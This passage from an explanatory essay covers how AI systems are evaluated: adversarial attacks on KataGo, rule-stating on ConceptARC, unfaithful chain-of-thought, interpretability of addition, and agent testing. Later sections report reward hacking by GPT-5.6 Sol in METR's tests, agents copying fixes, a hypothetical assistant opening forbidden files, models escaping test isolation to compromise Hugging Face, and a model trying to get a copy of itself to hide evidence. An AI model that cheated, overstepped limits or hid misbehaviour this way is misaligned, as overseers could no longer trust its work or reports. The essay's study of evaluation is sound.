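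This test was more hostile than the others because the attacker had a very large number of attempts to find a weakness. A program with the same chance to study one human champion might find a weakness too. But a human player of modest strength can see that the ring is in danger, and building one doesn't change the rules of Go. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so it had probably encountered very few positions like these.

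KataGo's developers responded by training it on examples of the trap. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that repair and two others: training KataGo through repeated rounds against new attackers, and replacing the type of network. Some of the repaired programs could stop the original attack, but the researchers then trained new attackers that beat all three in most games. The new attacker won 91% of its games against the version trained on examples of the trap. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring.

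### Do newer models fix these failures?

Many published failures are gone a year or two later, so an old failure is poor evidence about a current model. The clearest case is the altered-alphabet study, which tested models that are now several generations old. GPT-4 with access to code had already closed much of the gap. The study therefore doesn't prove that language models can't make analogies. Gu and colleagues also found that newer models did modestly better even on the altered medical questions.

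The X-ray problem has lasted longer. The classifiers of 2020 are obsolete, but Lotfinia and colleagues still found models in 2026 that ignored the image or failed to follow it. A more powerful model won't necessarily solve this, because it may just get better at reading the side markers. Choosing models by their scores on questions that don't need the image won't necessarily solve it either.

None of the repairs tested in 2024 removed the Go weakness. Of the four results, it is the hardest to blame on a lack of ability, because KataGo was already better than any human. The taxi result came from a network that the researchers built for the experiment, so it is a warning that good directions can hide flaws, but it is little evidence of how well any current product navigates.

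As with ARC, a later model may do better just because it has practised on similar problems. The Go researchers dealt with this by training new attackers after each repair. Without that step, two or three of the repairs might have looked successful.

Testers can't try every variation, however, so they have to guess which changes are worth trying, as Pfungst did when he decided to cover the horse's eyes. If a company says its new tax model no longer makes a mistake that customers found in the old one, a tester should write new returns that pose the same difficulty in a different form.

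## Are right answers reached for the right reasons?

Changing a question can expose a shortcut, but only if the tester thinks of a case where the shortcut fails. A more direct way to find out why a system gave a right answer is to ask it for its reasons. This takes little effort, but the stated reasons may have had nothing to do with the answer. Researchers can also examine the system's internal computation, which is slow and so far explains only part of how the system reaches its answers.

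### Puzzles that ask for a rule

ConceptARC is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in the same format as ARC, but easier. Each is about one of 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside. The set has ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, or 480 test grids in all.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave these puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model to state the rule as well as produce the grid. The models received the grids as rows of numbers in one condition, with a number for each colour, and as images in the other. The team also varied whether the models could write and run Python code and, for o3, how much it reasoned before answering.

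A grid counted as right only if every cell matched. Members of the team compared each rule by hand with the one the puzzle's designers had in mind, then classed it as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or incorrect because it didn't fit them. When four members independently judged the same 192 rules, any two agreed about 85% of the time.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and a person gave roughly that rule. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer only because of how the colours happened to be numbered. If the same picture were numbered differently, the rule could fail.

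The table shows the results when the models could use Python and had a medium amount of reasoning. The last column is calculated from the study's separate figures for right and wrong grids.

| | Right grids | Intended rule when the grid was right | Intended rule on all grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, numbers | 75.6% | 72.7% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, numbers | 60.4% | 72.4% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, numbers | 55.0% | 80.3% | 57.5% |
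| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 14.4% |
| People, images | 73% | 91.1% of rules the team could classify | Not known |

Melanie Mitchell, who worked on the study, rounds the main comparison in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* to about 70% for the models and 90% for people. The model o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did, but more than a quarter of o3's correct grids came with a rule that missed the concept or didn't fit the examples.

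When given numbers, o3 got about 20 percentage points more grids right than Claude, but the two stated the intended rule equally often (last column). Much of o3's lead came from puzzles where it found some other rule that worked. Claude also lost some points over formatting, because the scoring rejected right grids with stray brackets or commas. In a separate run without Python, accepting those grids raised Claude's accuracy from 60.2% to 72.5%.

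The comparison with people is less certain than it looks. The 2023 study that supplied the human data collected rules only for correct grids, and the team couldn't classify about 19% of those. If all the unclassified rules had missed the concept, the human figure would be 74%, about the same as the models'. People also saw pictures, so they couldn't have used the number codes. Beger and colleagues accept that people given rows of numbers might take some of the same shortcuts. They reply that they are arguing against inferring humanlike abstraction from a high score, and that this inference fails either way.

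A small follow-up tested whether a newer model depends on the number codes. The team replaced each digit with a symbol such as & or # and gave the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to GPT-5.2. Its accuracy over two runs was 77% and 81% with digits, and 63% and 67% with symbols. The team suspects that the model has become too used to the standard code. The experiment doesn't rule out that symbols are harder for a language model to process than digits.

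Scoring outputs alone overestimated these models when they read numbers, but underestimated them when they looked at pictures. With pictures, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Gemini stated the rule 23.5% of the time and produced the right grid 5.8% of the time. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Someone who scored only the grids would have concluded that Gemini had almost no grasp of the concepts.

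### More test grids for each puzzle

A solver who has the right rule should be able to apply it repeatedly. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles of this kind, each with ten test grids. The best of the eight open-weight language models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

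If the model's rule for each puzzle had been either perfect or useless, the model would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of puzzles and none in the rest. If it had had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of puzzles. The real figure lies between the two. The model probably had a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial rule for many others, though it may also have had some correct rules that it sometimes applied incorrectly.

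Mondorf and colleagues could also rule out defective puzzles as an explanation. They reviewed every puzzle by hand, and for 69% of them at least one model solved all ten grids.

They also trained a much smaller network, VARC, on the new puzzles alone. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of puzzles when given three examples per puzzle, and in 58% when given 24. More examples rule out more wrong rules, just as a few low earners in the training data would have ruled out system B's tax formula.

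### Defining a concept and using it

A model can also state a rule correctly and then break it. In one case, GPT-4o explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When the researchers asked it to fill in a missing word in an ABAB poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme, and it said so when they asked whether the word rhymed.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) named this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, fake settlements with nothing behind the façades. The paper starts from the premise that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch them.

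"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an understanding of a concept as a function *f* that sorts possible examples into valid and invalid. The correct function is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of all functions that people might have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions such that any function in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on those questions must be *f*\*. A model has potemkin understanding if its function agrees with *f*\* on the keystone but differs from it somewhere else. This can happen only if the model's function is outside *F*ₕ, and in that case a human exam can't be trusted to test the model.

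In the main experiment, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then tested the models on concepts they had defined correctly. The models had to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't qualify.

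Mancoridis and colleagues report average failure rates of 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. They doubled the classification error rate so that 1 would represent guessing, which gets half of yes-or-no questions wrong. The models therefore misclassified about 27% of the examples. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger, and halves all of them. But according to the paper's caption, only the classification figures were scaled, so the other two rates should stay at 40%.

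The post's more serious complaint is that the study has no human baseline. Students often memorise a definition without being able to use it, so a correct definition may not show that someone understands a concept, even when that someone is a person. The researchers had partly addressed this by also requiring several correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept, but its success on further questions improved only modestly. They also judged that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes, but they didn't test this by giving people the same tasks.

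There is some reason to doubt that judgment. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and language models on short problems about everyday causes and effects, some of which differed by a single word that changed the right answer. People and models tended to get similar problems wrong. These tasks differ from those discussed above, but they show that people can also give an odd mixture of right and wrong answers.

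A human baseline matters for the claim that human exams are invalid for models, but much less for someone deciding whether to use one of these models. If a model can explain that a home office must be used only for work, but then allows the deduction for a room with a guest bed, the tax return is wrong even if many people would have made the same mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept. They asked a model for an example or non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether its answer qualified as an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. This suggests that longer reasoning reduces inconsistency, at least in this test.

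That pattern doesn't hold in another test, where models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and then graded the answers. o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o. In one example from Claude, one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. Claude correctly answered that the two people are third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong. The researchers count this as a failure of understanding in the grader, but it could also be a mistake in a fiddly calculation, and the test doesn't distinguish the two.

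### Answers without proofs

A mathematical proof is a stricter kind of stated reason, because a reader can check every step without knowing how its author found it.

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, most of them within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried each problem four times. Two experts who had been on, or close to, their countries' olympiad teams graded the proofs for each problem. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the 11 scored below 5%. The same generation of models did about as well as top human competitors on AIME, which asks only for final numerical answers.

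The olympiad problems are also harder than AIME's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking for a proof. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) describes a later project, the Open Proof Corpus, that compared final answers with proofs on the same problems. It also found that a right answer was a poor guide to whether the proof was valid.

The fifth olympiad problem shows how that can happen. It asks for which positive whole numbers *k* the following expression is a whole number for every positive whole number *n*:

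(1/(*n* + 1)) × (C(*n*, 0)^*k* + C(*n*, 1)^*k* + … + C(*n*, *n*)^*k*)

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. For *n* = 2 the expression is (2 + 2^*k*)/3, which is a whole number only when *k* is even, so no odd *k* works. Trying a few even values suggests that they all work, and they do. A solver could therefore find the right answer in a minute without having written most of the proof. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem.

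The graders repeatedly saw models check small cases and then assert that the pattern always holds. This is reasonable when only the final answer earns credit. Training on final answers had other effects too. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition in the fifth problem, but gave only 2 as its final answer, apparently because it treated every problem as having a single number as its answer.

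Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed success, though in two attempts o3 wrote that it couldn't give a rigorous proof. Other models didn't reliably catch the errors either. Petrov and colleagues had three of them grade the proofs, and gave them a correct solution and a marking scheme. Two consistently gave too much credit, in one case about 22 times the human score. The third was closer to the human scores but favoured models from its own developer.

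The low scores soon went out of date. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with written proofs, enough for a gold medal. By 2026, AI systems were also producing proofs in research mathematics, where there is no answer key. Some write their proofs in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a computer check each step, and a proof that passes is valid however the system came up with it.

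### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

A valid proof justifies an answer but may not faithfully explain how the system got it. A model might guess the answer first and look for a justification afterwards. In the ConceptARC study, the rules the models stated matched their grids in more than 92% of the cases the team checked, and in 98% for o3 with numbers. This shows that the rules and grids agreed, including when both were wrong, but it is weaker evidence that the rules produced the grids, because a model could work out a grid some other way and then describe it. Mitchell calls such statements only a first approximation to the mechanism.

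Researchers can test the faithfulness of a model's explanation by changing something that should be irrelevant and checking whether the explanation mentions its influence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions twice, once normally and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint in its written reasoning in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in about 39%.

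In the remaining cases, the written reasoning usually reached the hinted answer through what looked like an ordinary argument. Suppose a taxpayer mentions that her friend got a home-office deduction, and a model then allows her one, citing the size of the room and the hours she works there. Those reasons might be good, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the model would have refused the deduction if she hadn't mentioned her friend.

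Sometimes a model's written reasoning contains the right consideration, but the model doesn't use it in its answer. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge definitions, some of which the researchers had made false, for instance by leaving out an essential part. In 78 cases, two reasoning models both accepted a false definition that at least one model without written reasoning had rejected. Often they seem to have filled in the missing part themselves. In some cases, though, a model's reasoning identified the problem and the model still accepted the definition.

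In 2026 most researchers treat written reasoning as useful but incomplete evidence. It tends to be most informative when the model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, because the answer then has to depend on what it wrote, and less informative when the model could have answered at once. Reasoning that openly describes a bad method is a good reason to worry about the answer, but reasoning that looks fine is a much weaker reason to trust it.

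### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Simple addition provides the clearest example of a model describing one method while using another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer without writing any steps.

The researchers first built a more readable stand-in for the model, which describes the model's internal activity in terms of "features". Each feature becomes active for something recognisable, such as a number close to 36 or a number that ends in 9. They then traced which features influenced which others between the question and the answer. The stand-in could be wrong, so they also suppressed or boosted particular features in the original model to see whether its output changed as they had predicted from the trace.

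The model turned out to calculate along two paths at once:

1. The rough path uses features for the approximate size of each number, and concludes that the sum is somewhere near 92.
2. The exact path looks only at the last digits. It has features that respond to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and these indicate that the sum ends in 5.
3. The model combines the two. A number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

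This works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the only candidate is 95. The rough path can be off by several units and the answer will still be right, as long as its range includes the true sum and no other number with the same last digit.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in schools. This method is correct, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They think the model learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to do addition by whatever means improved its predictions in training.

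The model's method can be sound even though it differs from the one the model described. The features for last digits were also active in different settings, such as when the model worked out the year of a journal article from its volume number. They look like part of a general procedure, because memorising the sum of 36 and 59 would not explain their activity there.

Wrong answers might not have revealed the difference either. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and so does a model whose rough path comes out a little too low, because the last digit is still right. A teacher who saw only that mistake would probably conclude that the model had forgotten to carry.

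The finding applies to mental arithmetic in one model that is now old. If a model writes out each column and the carried 1, later steps can use what it wrote, and the written method may well be the one it actually uses. A model that sends the sum to a calculator uses another method, and a log of the calculator's inputs is enough to check it.

### The same picture from two networks

The addition circuit is orderly enough to explain in three steps. Some researchers suspect that much of what goes on inside neural networks is far less orderly, even when the outputs are perfect. Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point in the picture and returns the colour at that point.

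The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second in the standard way to copy the first one's picture. The pictures were almost identical, but altering single connections had very different effects in the two networks. In the first, changing one connection opened and closed the mouth, and changing another affected an eye. In the second, changing a connection usually distorted the picture in ways unrelated to the parts of a face.

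Kumar and colleagues call the second network's organisation fractured and entangled. It stores facts that could be stored as one, such as the skull's symmetry, in separate pieces, and it mixes up things that should be independent. They suggest that large models may have the same problem, which could make them worse at learning new things and handling unfamiliar cases. An AI tax preparer organised like this might calculate every current return correctly but store the same tax threshold in a dozen places, so updating it for a new law would fix some calculations and break others.

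The skull experiment, however, is weak evidence about large models. The second network had only one picture to copy, so it gained nothing by learning that a mouth can open. A language model learns from widely varied text, and storing a fact once and reusing it should help it predict more of that text. The first network was also unusual because people had chosen its ancestors at each stage by how their pictures looked.

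Mondorf and colleagues looked for organisation in much larger models. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity just after it had read a puzzle's three examples, and averaged it over eight different sets of examples for the same puzzle. Then they checked whether that activity was more similar to the activity for a puzzle that shared a property with the first or for one that didn't. If the property made no difference, the puzzle that shared it would be closer 50% of the time.

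Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, were closer up to 73% of the time. At the same layer of the network, the figure was 64.5% for puzzles about the same ConceptARC concept and 62.5% for puzzles with the same kind of layout. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure for puzzles with the same operation was still about 72%. So the model had grouped the puzzles in a meaningful way, though more by what the solver has to do than by the concepts the designers had in mind.

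Orderly representations didn't guarantee good results. VARC, the small network trained from scratch, grouped puzzles by operation even more clearly, at 86%, yet with the same three examples per puzzle it got only 18% of the test grids right. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because VARC stores what it has learned about each puzzle in a different form. Still, VARC could apparently identify the kind of operation a puzzle required and carry it out wrongly. The skull network, by contrast, produced perfect output with disorganised internal representations.

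### How much researchers can see

Mondorf and colleagues say their evidence is only correlational, because they didn't alter the model's activity to see whether it would then perform a different operation. Lindsey and colleagues did run such experiments, which is the main reason to take their account of addition seriously.

But their methods also have limits. The readable stand-in only approximates the original model and leaves part of its activity unexplained. The researchers reported that their traces gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. Even for a prompt of a few dozen words, a person needed several hours to work out what the features were doing, and a single tax return can involve many pages of documents. Most people who want to test a commercial model also can't get access to its weights.

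A trace also explains how a model answered one prompt, and the model may answer another differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths, but it may not add 4,836 and 7,259 the same way. The rough path would have to be far more precise to pick out the right number, which gives a tester a good reason to try longer sums.

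## When does the route matter even though the result is right?

Researchers need hours to trace how a model adds two numbers, but with a complete log they can check in minutes which files an AI agent opened. An agent is a model that acts through software over many steps, choosing each one based on what has happened so far. It may search a disk, run programs or send messages on the way to its result, so it can break rules and cause damage in ways that a model answering a single question can't.

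### A correct form and a forbidden folder

Suppose a taxpayer asks an AI assistant to fill in the form for her home-office deduction. She tells it to use the folder of household bills and leave the divorce papers alone. The form asks for the floor area of her flat, which isn't in any of the bills. The assistant opens the divorce papers, finds the area in a surveyor's valuation, completes the form correctly and reports that it has finished.

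An examiner who checks the form will find nothing wrong. She would also find nothing if she compared every document on the computer with a copy made beforehand, because reading a document doesn't change its text. An assistant that asked the taxpayer for the floor area instead would have left the same form and the same documents, so a check that looks only at the end state has to give both assistants the same score. A log of opened files would distinguish the two assistants.

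The taxpayer may care about the breach even if it has no consequences, since the papers may contain things she had promised to keep private. The breach is also evidence, though weak, that the assistant tends to ignore instructions, which she couldn't tell from the correct form. An assistant that ignored an instruction because it was holding up the work might later make a payment it had been told not to make.

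Agents taking tests can also pursue a high score in ways the testers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in June 2025 that it was seeing increasingly clear examples on its own tasks. A year later, the problem was bad enough to spoil one of its main measurements.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time.

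To find that length, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write such a curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* controls how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2. In an invented case with *h* = 2 hours and *k* = 1, the model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

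The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

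METR runs each task six times and scores the results with software. Because the scoring is automatic, METR also looks for runs that got a good score illegitimately. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspect runs, and human reviewers decide whether each flagged run counts as a success.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI was about to release. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. It counted it as cheating when a model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy the task ruled out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

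METR's usual rule is to count such runs as failures. It also tried leaving them out and counting them as successes:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is nearly seven full-time working weeks.

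Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats successfully on four. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are left out (three of six), and 70% if it counts as success. The counting rule therefore determines whether tasks of that length are beyond the model's horizon, exactly at it or well within it. The effect is largest when the cheating happens on the longest tasks, because few other results help locate where the success curve falls to 50%.

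METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. The 270-hour figure is far outside the range its tasks can measure, since METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The resulting interval runs up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

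The 11.3-hour figure avoids those problems, but it depends on METR having caught the cheating. A run with undetected cheating counts as a success under every rule, which would make the horizon too long. The figure could also understate the model's competence, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR adds that prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different horizon with slightly different instructions.

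Someone who wants work done within the rules should give the 11.3-hour figure the most weight, because a run that broke the rules is no use to them. Getting around a test also takes skill, which matters to someone worried about what a model could do to a computer system. But the task was meant to measure a different skill, so counting both in the same score reduces its construct validity.

METR still judged, from other benchmark scores and the general trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI supplied those scores and reviewed METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

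METR has since updated its tests, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the November update adds tasks that take people much longer, and some that are more open-ended. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Longer tasks should help with models that have outgrown the old set, but they don't settle how to count a run in which the model cheats.

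### Code that passes its tests

Cheating is only one reason an automatic score can be too high. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source software projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of a problem, and has to write a fix. The fix counts as correct only if it passes two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set checks that the fix solves the problem, and the other checks that it hasn't broken anything that worked before.

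A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, apply a wider standard. In a March study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 fixes by five AI models. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each fix. METR counted a fix as rejected if it had already failed the automatic tests.

Reviewers can be inconsistent, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes approved would get an adjusted score of 50%. The models' scores from the maintainers were about 35 percentage points lower than their scores on the automatic tests before this adjustment, and about 24 points lower after it. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI fixes that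 pass the tests, even allowing for the reviewers' inconsistency.

Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the project. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the test results and about eight minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because the problems don't vary enough in length to fit the curve well, but METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

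The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because each had a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the style problems, so it doesn't claim the models couldn't write acceptable code. But someone using them in the same way would still have had to revise the code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller comparison, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The model passed the projects' tests in 38% of runs. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed, and found none acceptable without changes. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the project's tests had missed.

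The staff estimated that the four solutions would take 26 minutes each to fix, while the 18 tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The model had therefore done useful work, but a user who trusted the test results would have thought the solutions were finished.

These faults are in the code, so the maintainers found them by examining it more thoroughly than the tests did, without needing to know how the model had written it. The tax equivalent is a return with the right figures but supporting papers so muddled that next year's accountant has to start again.

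But in several runs of the 2025 comparison, the agent had found the human programmer's solution online. METR excluded these runs because a copied fix doesn't show that the model could have written it. A maintainer reading the code might have been happy with it and could have missed the copying, which was revealed only by the record of what the agent did.

### Tests that reject correct code

Automatic tests can also be too harsh. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

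They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things not requested in the description. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a fix for three bugs.

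OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, and nobody audited the problems OpenAI didn't pick in the same way.

METR's maintainers seem to have found tests rejecting valid fixes much less often. They looked at AI fixes that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of those problems. But METR hadn't specifically selected problems that a strong model often failed. Also, a fix that fails a faulty test can still be wrong. The two results are compatible if most rejected fixes are bad and the unfair rejections are concentrated in a minority of difficult problems. As models improve, those problems make up more of their remaining failures, so the unfair tests matter more.

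Passing an unfair test can be suspicious. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't specify, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got each recent model it tested, including models from Anthropic and Google, to reproduce a human fix or details of the problem text for some problems. An honest programmer who had never seen the original fix would probably have failed such tests.

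OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation later in the year after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit of its 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as possibly faulty. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgment, and confirmed 200 (27.4% of all tasks). Engineers confirmed 249 (34.1%) in a separate review. Some tests were too strict, and others were weak enough to pass an incomplete fix. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

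The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen to 80.3%, which is surprisingly high for a test with so many faults. If the engineers were right, about 25% of tasks were faulty for reasons other than weak tests, such as demanding something the description left out. A model that failed all of those could score at most about 75%, so the best model must have passed some of them. It may have guessed sensibly from the surrounding code or seen the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

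OpenAI has an interest in these audits, since some of its models' failures can be blamed on faulty tests, but it also published evidence against its models' successes. It found the faults partly by reading failed attempts, which shows that looking beyond the score can raise an evaluator's opinion of a model as well as lower it.

### Are side effects just more output?

People who think only results count have a good reply to the case of the forbidden folder. Everything an agent does to the world is part of its output, including opening a file, leaking a bank statement or breaking a database. An evaluator who leaves these out of the score has defined the output too narrowly and should measure more of it, which doesn't require asking how the system thinks.

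Much of this is right. The maintainers in METR's study found the clumsy fixes just by judging the code more fully than the tests had. Harm to other people also counts against an agent, whatever happened inside it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. What the models did mattered far more than their test scores. Evaluators can count such damage without examining the model's internals or comparing it with a person.

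They do, however, have to record what the agent does while it works. Output-based evaluation scores the final result, so a measure that includes every file opened along the way is process-based, even if those steps are called "outputs". This is partly a dispute about words, but it affects what an evaluator has to ask for. A taxpayer who receives a finished return can't apply the fuller measure unless the preparer also gives her the log.

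She also needs to know the rules. Opening the divorce papers has the same physical effects whether or not their owner has forbidden it, so a list of effects wouldn't show that a rule was broken. Someone who defends judging AI by its outputs can add "broke an instruction" to the list of bad results, which works well when the instruction is explicit. This is harder when the agent has to infer what its user would object to.

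Measuring outputs more fully would not have fixed METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could have listed each instance of cheating it detected as a harmful output, but it would still have had to decide whether to count those runs as failures, successes or no evidence at all. That decision depends on which ability the test is supposed to measure and whether the model showed it in that run, so cheating can make a score useless even if it harms nobody.

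Counting harms also misses risks that haven't yet caused any. Suppose one assistant checks the address before it emails a tax return, and another relies on its memory. If the second is nearly always right, both may send 300 returns without a mistake. Someone reading their logs would see that only one checks. With enough cases, the difference would also appear in the results, but only after someone's return had gone to the wrong person.

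Tests can miss this kind of risk. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differ from real work, including that very few of them penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that people can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about AI's wider effects. That seems too strong, since the tasks measure some ability to write software. But a test that doesn't involve other people's property can't measure how careful an agent is with it.

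The hardest problem for the reply is that people can measure only the side effects they detect. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI had shared with METR already included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. According to METR, finding out whether a model has only become better at evading monitoring requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing doesn't provide.

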